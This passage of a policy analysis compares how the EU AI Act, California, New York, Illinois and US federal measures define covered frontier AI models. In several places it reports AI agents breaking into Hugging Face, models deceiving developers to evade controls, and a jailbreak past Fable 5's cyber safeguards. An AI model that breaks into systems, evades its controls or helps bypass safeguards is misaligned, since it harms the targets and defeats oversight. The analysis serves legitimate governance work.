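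Under the presumption, the developer must show that a model lacks a hazardous capability, so the model remains covered if testing is inconclusive.

The developer of an obsolete model such as GPT-4 would have a fairly good argument that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, because it no longer comes close to the most advanced models. A video generator is a harder case. Its developer could easily show that it gives no help with virology, but systemic risk under the Act extends to effects on society as a whole, which could include large-scale disinformation. Developers of leading models have weaker arguments, and a company that advertises its new model as the best in the world will struggle to persuade the Commission that the model lacks high-impact capabilities.

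The Commission can also designate a model that is below the compute threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. It must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models with high-impact capabilities. Annex XIII to the Act lists seven criteria for this decision, including the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. This power exists for efficient models such as Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5. The developer of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

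*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* observes that, under this arrangement, crossing the compute threshold is sufficient but not necessary to bring a model into the law's scope. The order's interim threshold had been both sufficient and necessary. The Commission can also amend the 10^25 figure and add benchmarks as algorithms and hardware improve, without a new statute.

The "high-impact capabilities" definition can miss dangerous models because it compares a model's general ability with that of the most advanced current models. Suppose a model matches the best models of 2026 and can help a novice with a biological weapon. By 2028 it may be far behind the best models and so no longer have high-impact capabilities, although it would help the novice just as much. The main definition in Executive Order 14110 avoided this problem because it was based on performance at dangerous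 tasks, but developers had much more difficulty telling whether their models were covered.

Little is known so far about how these powers work in practice. The duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine them until August 2026. By April 2026, the Commission had still not committed to updating the compute threshold, as Bertuzzi reported.

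### Scope and duties in SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses training compute rather than capability to decide which models it covers. AGORA's copy of the law defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose one) trained with more than 10^26 operations.

The law then defines two groups of companies. A frontier developer is one that has trained a frontier model, or started to, and has itself used or intends to use more than 10^26 operations on it. The second condition protects companies that build on other people's work. A start-up that downloads an open-weight frontier model and fine-tunes it with 10^23 operations does not become a frontier developer, because somebody else did nearly all of the training. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the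 previous calendar year.

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a short report about each new model, with details such as its intended uses and any general restrictions on them. The law deals with capability in its requirement for a safety framework, which applies only to large frontier developers. The framework must describe how the company defines and assesses thresholds for deciding whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk", and what precautions the company takes as a result. The company must comply with its framework.

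SB 53 requires large developers to have capability thresholds, such as Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2, but lets each company choose its own. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This would make public a change of wording like the one Anthropic made to CB-2 in May 2026, but the law sets no minimum standard to keep companies from making their thresholds too lenient.

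Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any catastrophic risks they find from using their models internally. A company may use a powerful model for months before selling access to it, and a definition that applied only after release would not cover the model during that time.

### What happened to "dangerous capability"

An earlier version of SB 53 had a separate definition of "dangerous capability". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), its analysis for a hearing that July, lists four abilities:

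- providing expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- conducting a cyberattack or assisting in one;
- acting with limited human intervention in a way that would be extortion, theft or a serious or violent felony if a human did it;
- evading the control of the developer or user.

Even then, the bill applied to any developer that had trained at least one model with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of the definition. The bill used capability to define harm, describing a catastrophic risk as a risk of mass casualties or enormous damage from an incident "involving a dangerous capability".

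The July version gave risk a small role in determining which of a covered company's models were subject to the duties. The duties extended to all of its foundation models, including smaller ones, but the company could exclude those that posed no material catastrophic risk if it explained how it had done so.

By September, the bill was much narrower. According to that month's analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the legislature had excluded every foundation model below the compute threshold and folded the definition of dangerous capabilities into that of catastrophic risk. The bill no longer covered a covered company's smaller models, even one that was unusually good at finding software flaws. This exclusion was substantial because distillation can produce a strong model with relatively little compute.

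The cyberattack item also changed. In July, a model had a dangerous capability if it could assist in a cyberattack. The final law counts a cyberattack only if the model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight. If a criminal asks a model for an exploit and then directs the attack personally, the attack does not count. This is a serious gap, given that engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training got working exploits from Claude Mythos Preview by asking for them. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the final law still covers expert-level assistance to a human attacker.

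Capability thresholds were added to the developers' duties at about the same time. The committee proposed them in July to follow more of the recommendations from an expert group convened by Governor Newsom. As a result, the final law has no separate legal term for a dangerous capability and instead requires the largest companies to decide what counts as one.

The legislature also took away the Attorney General's power to change by regulation which developers the bill covered. The Department of Technology can now only recommend changes, and the legislature has to pass a new statute to make them. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, criticised the law for lacking "updateability". ARI wanted federal agencies to be able to start formal standard-setting and hold companies to the results. The criticism is convincing because the law's main threshold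 is an amount of compute, and the capability that developers can get from 10^26 operations changes every year.

### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

New York's RAISE Act began as a stricter bill. In November 2025, ARI praised it for barring companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. That rule would have tied a company's duties to its model's capabilities much more strongly than SB 53 does, because the company would have had to act on a bad test result, not just publish it. Someone, probably a court, would also have had to decide how much risk was unreasonable.

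The March 2026 amendment brought the act much closer to California's law, which has the same compute threshold. It also removed the provision on distilled models, one of the few attempts to cover strong models that had used little compute of their own. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million of annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

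Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Audits should make it harder for a company to ignore its own capability thresholds. But if auditors check only whether companies followed their frameworks, a company with very high thresholds can pass easily.

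### The FRONTIER Act

Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argues that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance across the United States and beyond. The main federal proposal, Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925; House of Representatives, 2026), supports this, because it takes much of its language almost word for word from the California law. It has the same compute threshold, the same definition of a foundation model and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk. The bill dates from July 2026, and Congress has not passed it.

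The bill sorts companies differently, by both their revenue and their spending on AI over the previous 36 months. A company has to meet both conditions to be in a tier:

| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| Large frontier developer | more than $50 million | at least $1 billion |
| Very large frontier developer | more than $5 billion | at least $10 billion |

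Large frontier developers would have to publish a framework with capability thresholds, as in California, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that they followed it. Very large ones would also be assessed by an independent organisation licensed by the government. The assessors would judge whether the company's precautions were adequate to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. They would have to consider what the model could do, so capability would matter more in this duty than anywhere in SB 53. The bill leaves the methods to the assessors, who would have to propose benchmarks when they applied for a licence and could lose it if their methods became obsolete.

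Counting spending makes it harder for a company to stay below a tier by earning little. The bill counts spending regardless of how the company treats it in its accounts or tax returns. It also counts money spent on security and evaluation, so a company close to the limit could enter a higher tier by testing its models more thoroughly.

In its definition of harm, California's SB 53 refers to "expert-level assistance" with a weapon, which sets a level of skill. The federal FRONTIER Act refers instead to "assistance that is not publicly available", which requires a comparison with what everyone can already get. The bill also adds cyber weapons to the list, which would close much of the gap for attacks that a human directs.

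Like any other baseline, the level of publicly available assistance can change. Suppose a free open-weight model already gives good advice on growing a dangerous virus, and a company releases a new model that gives equally good advice. Under SB 53, the new model can still pose a catastrophic risk if the advice is at expert level. Under the FRONTIER Act, the company could argue that the assistance is already publicly available, so the baseline would rise with each open-weight release.

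A regulator could reply that the FRONTIER Act, like SB 53, separately excludes information that is publicly accessible from a source "other than a foundation model". Those words would have little purpose if help from another AI model already counted as publicly available, so a court could decide that only non-AI sources belong in the baseline. Congress could prevent the dispute by adding the same words to the definition of assistance.

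The bill would let the Department of Commerce's new Under Secretary for AI Security update the compute, revenue and spending thresholds, but only by raising them. The official must aim to include models and developers that present catastrophic risk and exclude those that do not, and must consider advances in algorithmic efficiency. These instructions conflict with the ban on lowering thresholds, because more efficient algorithms are a reason to lower the compute threshold. The Under Secretary could conclude that models trained with 3 × 10^25 operations had become dangerous but would have no power to cover them.

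### California's bills of December 2026

On 7 December 2026, two California legislators introduced bills that would lower the compute threshold to 10^25. Neither is law, and the legislative session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027 (White, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*).

AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would revise SB 53. *ASSURE Act* (2026), a summary by the bill's author, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, states that some duties would apply to all frontier developers and the strongest only to those that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. This spending test would replace SB 53's revenue test. The largest developers would have to accept state-assigned evaluators working inside the company.

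In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports the bill and describes it as SB 53 with "actual enforcement" and a lower compute threshold. The bill also treats AI that improves itself as a catastrophic risk. "Dangerous capability" appears to return as a separate term, since Mowshowitz discusses it among the bill's definitions. Which developers the bill covers would still depend on compute and spending, not on this term. But developers would have to assess their frontier models for catastrophic risk before using them internally as well as before releasing them.

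One reason for the bill is that SB 53's definitions of harm also determine what companies must report. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan considers it unclear whether California law required OpenAI to report this. Under SB 53, losing control of a model is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm is reportable only if it results from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines using high minimums for casualties and damage. A company might also have to report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, but only if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. An AI system can therefore show an alarming ability without causing a reportable incident. AB 1 would cover incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, and the FRONTIER Act would count any loss of control as an incident.

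SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, is instead meant to slow AI development. It would limit the share of a company's computing used for frontier research and make companies wait before using a new model to help develop the next one. The version that Senator Josh Becker introduced leaves the percentage and the waiting period blank. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain in *Analyzing SB 27* that both limits would apply to companies that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier research and development in the past year and had trained a model with more than 10^25 operations.

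Lifland and colleagues, who advised one of the bill's co-sponsors, support the bill but strongly object to exempting models below 10^25 operations. A company could do its research with smaller models, which the limits would not cover. They think algorithms are improving fast enough for a newly trained small model to outperform the older, larger models that a company could still use during a waiting period of several months. The spending test has the same problem, because it counts only money spent on models above the threshold. Companies might also let start-ups do the research with their models and then benefit from the results.

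The exemption is a more serious weakness in SB 27 than in a transparency law. A company has little reason to sell a worse model to avoid publishing a report, but it may be willing to use a slightly worse model internally if doing so removes a limit on its research.

### The definitions compared

| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | Who or what it covers | Where capability comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
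| Executive Order 14110, main definition | revoked January 2025 | large models that perform well at dangerous tasks | scope |
| Executive Order 14110, interim definition | revoked January 2025 | models above 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological data | not used |
| SB 1047, May 2024 | replaced by later versions | models above 10^26 operations, or expected to perform as well as such a model in 2024 | scope, and definition of hazardous capability |
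| SB 1047, final version | vetoed September 2024 | models above 10^26 operations and $100 million | duties and definition of harm |
| EU AI Act | in force | models with high-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 operations | scope, through a presumption and designation |
| SB 53 (California) | in force | developers of models above 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500 million revenue | duties and definition of harm |
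| RAISE Act (New York), as amended | takes effect January 2027 | developers of models above 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500 million revenue | duties |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | takes effect January 2027 | large frontier developers | duties |
| FRONTIER Act | proposed | developers of models above 10^26 operations, in tiers by revenue and AI spending | duties and definition of harm |
| AB 1 (California) | proposed | developers of models above 10^25 operations, with more duties above $100 million AI spending | duties and definition of harm |
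| SB 27 (California) | proposed | developers of models above 10^25 operations with AI spending above $1 billion | mainly reports to the state |

Of the laws in the table that are in force or about to take effect, only the EU's can cover a model because of a measured capability. The American states have instead made assessing capabilities a duty for companies that already know the law applies to them. This gives developers certainty about their legal position, but it also means that even an alarming test result cannot bring an uncovered developer under those laws.

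### Regulating developers instead of models

Most of the recent definitions depend partly on the company. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, 2025) goes further and argues that the law should focus on the large businesses that develop the most powerful AI rather than on individual models or uses. The law could identify these businesses by how much they spend on AI research and development.

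A definition based on a company's spending avoids several problems with compute. A company knows roughly what it will spend next year, so it can tell in advance whether it will be covered, and outsiders can check its accounts. It gains nothing by splitting a training run or starting from an existing model. A company-wide duty to test new models would apply to both GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, regardless of how post-training is counted. Company-wide duties can also cover laboratory security and the internal use of models that the company never releases.

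Spending is an even less direct measure of hazard than compute. A small team that distils a strong model cheaply, or trains a specialised biological one, may never spend enough to be covered. A company-based definition assumes that new dangers will appear first at the richest companies. This has mostly been true of the leading general-purpose models, but the definition gives no protection once other developers catch up.

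In October 2026, David Sacks, a technology investor whom President Trump chose as an adviser on AI, raised the opposite concern, that a threshold of 10^25 operations would reach start-ups. This is right as a statement about compute alone. If 10^26 operations cost somewhat more than $100 million in 2024, then 10^25 cost somewhat more than $10 million, which many venture-funded companies can afford, and prices have been falling.

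Whether it matters depends on what else is in the definition. Five invented developers show the difference. Each has had the same revenue and AI spending every year for three years, and all of its spending counts as frontier research and development:

| Developer | EU AI Act | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | AB 1 | SB 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established company: $10 billion revenue, $8 billion AI spending, 5 × 10^26 operations | presumed covered | all duties | very large tier | all duties | covered |
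| Rich newcomer: $10 million revenue, $1.5 billion AI spending, 2 × 10^26 operations | presumed covered | basic duties | below both tiers | all duties | covered |
| Mid-sized start-up: $30 million revenue, $150 million AI spending, 3 × 10^25 operations | presumed covered | not covered | not covered | all duties | not covered |
| Small start-up: $2 million revenue, $20 million AI spending, 1.2 × 10^25 operations | presumed covered | not covered | not covered | basic duties | not covered |
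| Efficient developer: $600 million revenue, $400 million AI spending, 7 × 10^24 operations | covered only if designated | not covered | not covered | not covered | not covered |

Sacks's objection is strongest for the mid-sized start-up under AB 1, which would have a state evaluator in its offices even though its model is much smaller than the leaders'. The small start-up would have only the basic duties, and SB 27 would affect neither company. A legislature that agreed with Sacks could raise AB 1's spending test and keep the 10^25 threshold.

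Revenue tests can miss a well-funded new company that has trained one of the largest models in the world but has hardly any customers. SB 53 does not require such a company to have a safety framework, and the FRONTIER Act would put it below both tiers. Revenue measures how much a company sells, which has very little to do with what its models can do. A spending test would cover this company immediately.

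The efficient developer is the hardest case for all of these definitions. It could have the most capable model of the five if its algorithms were good enough. The American laws and bills would not cover that model however much money the developer had, because each also requires a minimum amount of compute. The European Commission could designate the model, but would first need convincing evidence of what it can do.

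## A line set by government testing

The efficient developer's model would fall outside every American compute threshold, but a federal order of June 2026 could cover it. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), classes a model as a "covered frontier model" if it reaches a certain level on a government test of cyber ability, regardless of compute, revenue or spending. Both the test and the level are classified. The law firm Jenner & Block wrote in *New AI Executive Order* that this could signal a move away from the compute thresholds the federal government had used before.

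The test covers only cyber ability. A model that could guide a novice through growing a virus, but was poor at writing exploits, would fall below the threshold wherever it was set.

### Who tests and who decides

The order gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days, until 1 August, to develop the classified test and a voluntary framework for companies. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects classified government networks, sets the threshold but must consult other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI and has experience testing models from many developers through it, has only a consulting role in designing the process.

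Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and help choose the "trusted partners" who get the model early, such as operators of critical infrastructure. All of this is voluntary. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models, and it gives the government no power to extend the 30 days or stop a release. It also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model cannot sue under the order.

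The order's text sets the review in the 30 days before release to "other trusted partners", though press reports often describe it as the 30 days before public release. If a company plans to give a model to partners on 1 September and to the public on 1 October, the government could have it from 2 August. According to Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity*, an earlier plan would have given the government 90 days.

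Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) describes the review, citing people briefed at White House meetings. The models would stay in high-security environments, with limits on which employees could use them and detailed logs of who did. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part. The White House encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form. This makes sense because post-training can add substantially to a model's hacking ability, as it did for GLM-5.3.

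### What the government disclosed after August

On 3 August, a White House official said the framework had been ready by the deadline but declined to describe its contents. The order classifies the test but not the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes the official as saying that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

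Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from leaks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported that the White House showed the final version to a larger group of companies on 4 August but did not let them scan or photograph it. People who were briefed told Axios that the framework defines a covered frontier model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".

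If that account is right, the line depends on more than measured ability, because open-weight models fall outside it however well they score. The framework also reportedly states that nothing in it restricts open models after release. GLM-5.3 would therefore not be covered, despite its skill at building exploits. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), said the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for Chinese open models, since it relies on companies that want to cooperate with Washington. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that the administration was considering extending the framework to open models. But a pre-release review would still require the developer's agreement, which a Chinese company has little reason to give.

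Protect Democracy, a non-profit organisation, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. On 30 October, the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, despite what The Information, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, describes as an agreement between the two sides in September. The refusal came with an index of the records, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises:

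- The framework is seven pages long and dated 31 July.
- A seven-page draft of an executive order, dated 24 May, is the only record the government lists on its legal authority for the framework.
- The other 28 records, from 25 June to 17 September, are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners may use a covered model before release.

The government has therefore already treated at least one model as covered, and it was choosing partners five weeks before the framework was finished. The index does not name the models.

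The government withheld the framework partly on the ground that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". It cited the exemption for classified information, which is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. It also cited, among other grounds, a law on sharing cybersecurity information and the confidentiality of advice to the president. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these grounds.

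### Reasons for secrecy and objections to it

There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret. A developer that knew them could train its model to fail those tasks while leaving the underlying ability almost intact. Leaked answers would inflate later models' scores. Publishing a realistic test could also expose unpatched software flaws or show foreign governments which attacks the NSA considers difficult.

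The case for hiding the threshold is weaker. A company could aim just below a published threshold, but in a voluntary system it can avoid review more easily by not submitting the model. Gaming the threshold becomes a serious worry only if companies feel they have to submit their models.

There is even less reason to keep the procedure secret. A government can tell a company how long the review lasts, who can see its model and how officials choose trusted partners without revealing the test's answers. Britain's AISI has published the design, budget and results of its simulated networks, so a government can disclose much about a test and still keep the solutions secret.

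Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It asks for the framework's text, terms, participants and criteria for access, but not for the classified test or threshold. It argues that Congress cannot oversee a programme whose terms it has not seen, that courts cannot review decisions they cannot identify, and that companies left out cannot find out why. It also argues that secrecy hampers safety research. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company and outside evaluators published detailed accounts of what went wrong, but none of them could know whether the government's review tests for that kind of failure.

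The order gives a developer some certainty, because it can ask whether its own model is covered. But the answer applies only to that model and comes from the official who sets the threshold, and the developer can't check it. An investor or a hospital can't ask at all. The federal threshold does badly by California's criteria for a good definition, because a company can't work out before training whether a model will be covered, and outsiders can never verify the result.

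The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a July briefing for members of Congress, says that the order itself does not define a covered frontier model. It warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. It also warns that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers. Congress could keep the voluntary approach or require testing before release, as some proposed bills would.

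In September, Congress also had to decide whether to renew legal protections for companies that share cybersecurity information. The administration's new clearinghouse for software flaws, GOLD EAGLE, relied on those protections, and Protect Democracy argued that members needed to know how the clearinghouse worked before they voted.

Policy analysts with quite different politics have objected to the uncertainty. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the order a step in the right direction but criticised its lack of clear criteria for a covered model, according to The Register's *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers*. Theresa Payton, a former White House chief information officer under President George W. Bush, told Mitchell that nobody had a good understanding of what would get a model into trouble, and that the government did not have to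 choose between security and transparency. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported complaints from smaller AI companies. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered, and called the framework a "de facto" licensing system.

That description comes largely from what happened to two Anthropic models in June, before the framework existed. It may seem odd for an order that expressly rules out licensing.

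### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after the president signed the order. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong cybersecurity safeguards, and gave a small number of trusted organisations access to Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, for defensive work.

On Thursday evening, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told the administration that its researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that night or the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat.

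The formal directive arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The directive used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners, to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company could not check every user's nationality, so it shut off access for everyone. Protect Democracy says the government had never before used this authority to control access to an AI model.

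The next day, David Sacks, the president's adviser, gave the administration's account. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had found a way through the barrier between the consumer product and Mythos's full cyber abilities. He said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and "reluctantly" imposed the controls after Amodei refused. Sacks rejected the company's view that the bypass was minor, arguing that it gave access to what Anthropic itself had wanted the government to regulate as a cyberweapon.

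Officials had other concerns. In Axios' *"They screwed us"* (2026), the White House says it had threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign entity with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. An official also complained that the company knew a bypass was possible and released Fable 5 anyway. Another told Axios that the government had singled out Anthropic because other companies' models did not surpass the level set by Mythos. The official said any model at that level would have to go through the administration first, so that the government could strengthen its own defences.

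This position is coherent. If a new model can attack systems that older ones cannot, a few weeks' delay gives defenders time to prepare. Officials also have good reason to take a warning seriously when it comes from one of the company's own investors.

Anthropic disputed most of the account. It had told the government about the release several times in advance, and said it had explicit approval. A source close to the company denied that Anthropic had refused to resolve the problem, and said it had ended the foreign entity's access without any threat of export controls. Neither side has published a record of the conversations, so outsiders cannot tell who is right about the refusal. The officials also complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the executive order, but the order was voluntary, and the framework meant to explain how to follow it was still seven weeks away.

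The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the filter blocks the reported method in more than 99 percent of cases. It also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before. Anthropic says CAISI had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

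Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", in a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The word "approve" implies the kind of permission that the executive order disclaims. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. A company that has seen this will probably submit its next model for review, whatever the framework is called.

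### Anthropic's comparison with other models

In Amazon's report, Fable 5 identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic checked whether other models could do the same:

| What Fable 5 did in Amazon's report | Other models that could do it, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Identified the software flaws | Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and many other weaker models |
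| Demonstrated how to exploit one flaw | all eight models tested: Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 |

Haiku is Anthropic's line of small, cheap models, and Kimi K2.7 is a Chinese model. If they could produce the same demonstration, withdrawing Fable 5 did very little to keep that capability from attackers. Anthropic had shared Amazon's report with Katie Moussouris, a security expert. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents, and that defenders need AI models to do this kind of work.

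The comparison is limited because Anthropic ran it on its own product during a dispute, and its account omits how many attempts each model had and how much help the testers gave. The tests of small models on the flaws credited to Mythos Preview showed how much such help can matter. Neither Amazon's report nor the government's evidence is public.

Even if every result is right, the comparison covers only a few flaws, so it cannot show that Fable 5 and Haiku 4.5 are equally dangerous. Two models can do equally well on easy tasks and still differ on harder ones. Anthropic does not claim that the two are equally dangerous. It describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws, and argues only that the bypass did not release those abilities.

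The two sides were therefore comparing different things. The official who referred to the bar set by Mythos was comparing the underlying models, and the evidence from exploit tests and simulated networks supports the administration on that question. Anthropic was comparing what users could get from Fable 5 through the bypass with what they could already get elsewhere. The published evidence favours Anthropic on this narrower question, though all of it comes from the company. The administration could reply that a safeguard with one known weakness may have others, and that it could not wait to find out. The executive order sets no standard for how much confidence in safeguards to require.

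### Covering the model or the product

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. If the NSA tests that model without its filters, both products will fall on the same side of the threshold. If it tests each product as users receive it, Mythos 5 could be covered while Fable 5, which routes many cybersecurity questions to the weaker Opus 4.8, is not. The executive order refers to the capabilities of "AI models" without specifying which of these approaches applies.

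The government's actions in June leave unclear whether it was regulating the underlying model or the products built on it. It restricted both products because of a hole in the safeguards of one, which suggests that it was regulating the model. But it lifted the controls after Anthropic added a filter to Fable 5, which suggests that it was regulating the product, since the filter did not reduce what the model's weights could do. Mythos 5 came back first, even though it had fewer safeguards, because the government had approved the organisations that would use it.

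A statute could avoid this confusion by using the unfiltered model to decide which developers have duties, and setting release conditions for each product based on its filters and users. Under such a law, a bypass of Fable 5's filters might mean that the product no longer met its release conditions, but it would not change whether the model was covered. In that case, the law could require the government to present its evidence and give the company a set time to respond. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

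### Capability gain

When a bypass does come to light, someone has to judge how serious it is. In early July, Anthropic published a draft scale for this, which it is developing with partners that include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale has five levels, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Four scores determine the level:

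- capability gain, or how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have;
- breadth, or how many different targets and kinds of attack it works for;
- ease of weaponisation, or how little effort it takes to turn the bypass into a working attack;
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker could learn the method.

Capability gain is the uplift over a baseline that includes other AI models. If the gain is zero, the scoring stops and the bypass is at level 0, even if it is easy to use and widely known. By Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, the bypass that led to Fable 5's removal from the market would probably have been at or near level 0. The administration would presumably have scored it much higher, because Sacks thought it gave access to Mythos's full abilities. To resolve that disagreement under this scale, the two sides would have to establish how much capability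 the bypass added over the baseline.

Anthropic illustrates the baseline with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A bypass that let a model discover the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same bypass would score zero today, because every security scanner now detects the flaw.

Anthropic uses the same comparison to decide what Fable 5 should refuse. The filters are meant to block searches for flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find, and to be more lenient about flaws those models can find. A competitor's new release can therefore loosen the filters for some tasks. This is useful for defenders, who would otherwise lose access to routine help, but it risks raising the baseline with every release.

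The scale also gives the most weight to helping experts. A bypass gets the top score for capability gain if it produces expert-level results or significantly speeds up experts, and one question in the draft is whether the help is useful to them "and not only novices". That may suit cyberattacks, where skilled criminals do much of the damage, but it would be a poor fit for biological weapons, since laws such as SB 53 are concerned with a model that gives an ordinary person an expert's help.

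The draft does not assign scoring to an outside body. After adding up the four scores, an assessor may raise the level but not lower it. This protects against a company explaining away a bad result, but not against it setting the capability gain at zero in the first place. In June, that score depended on tests Anthropic ran itself and on a report that is not public.
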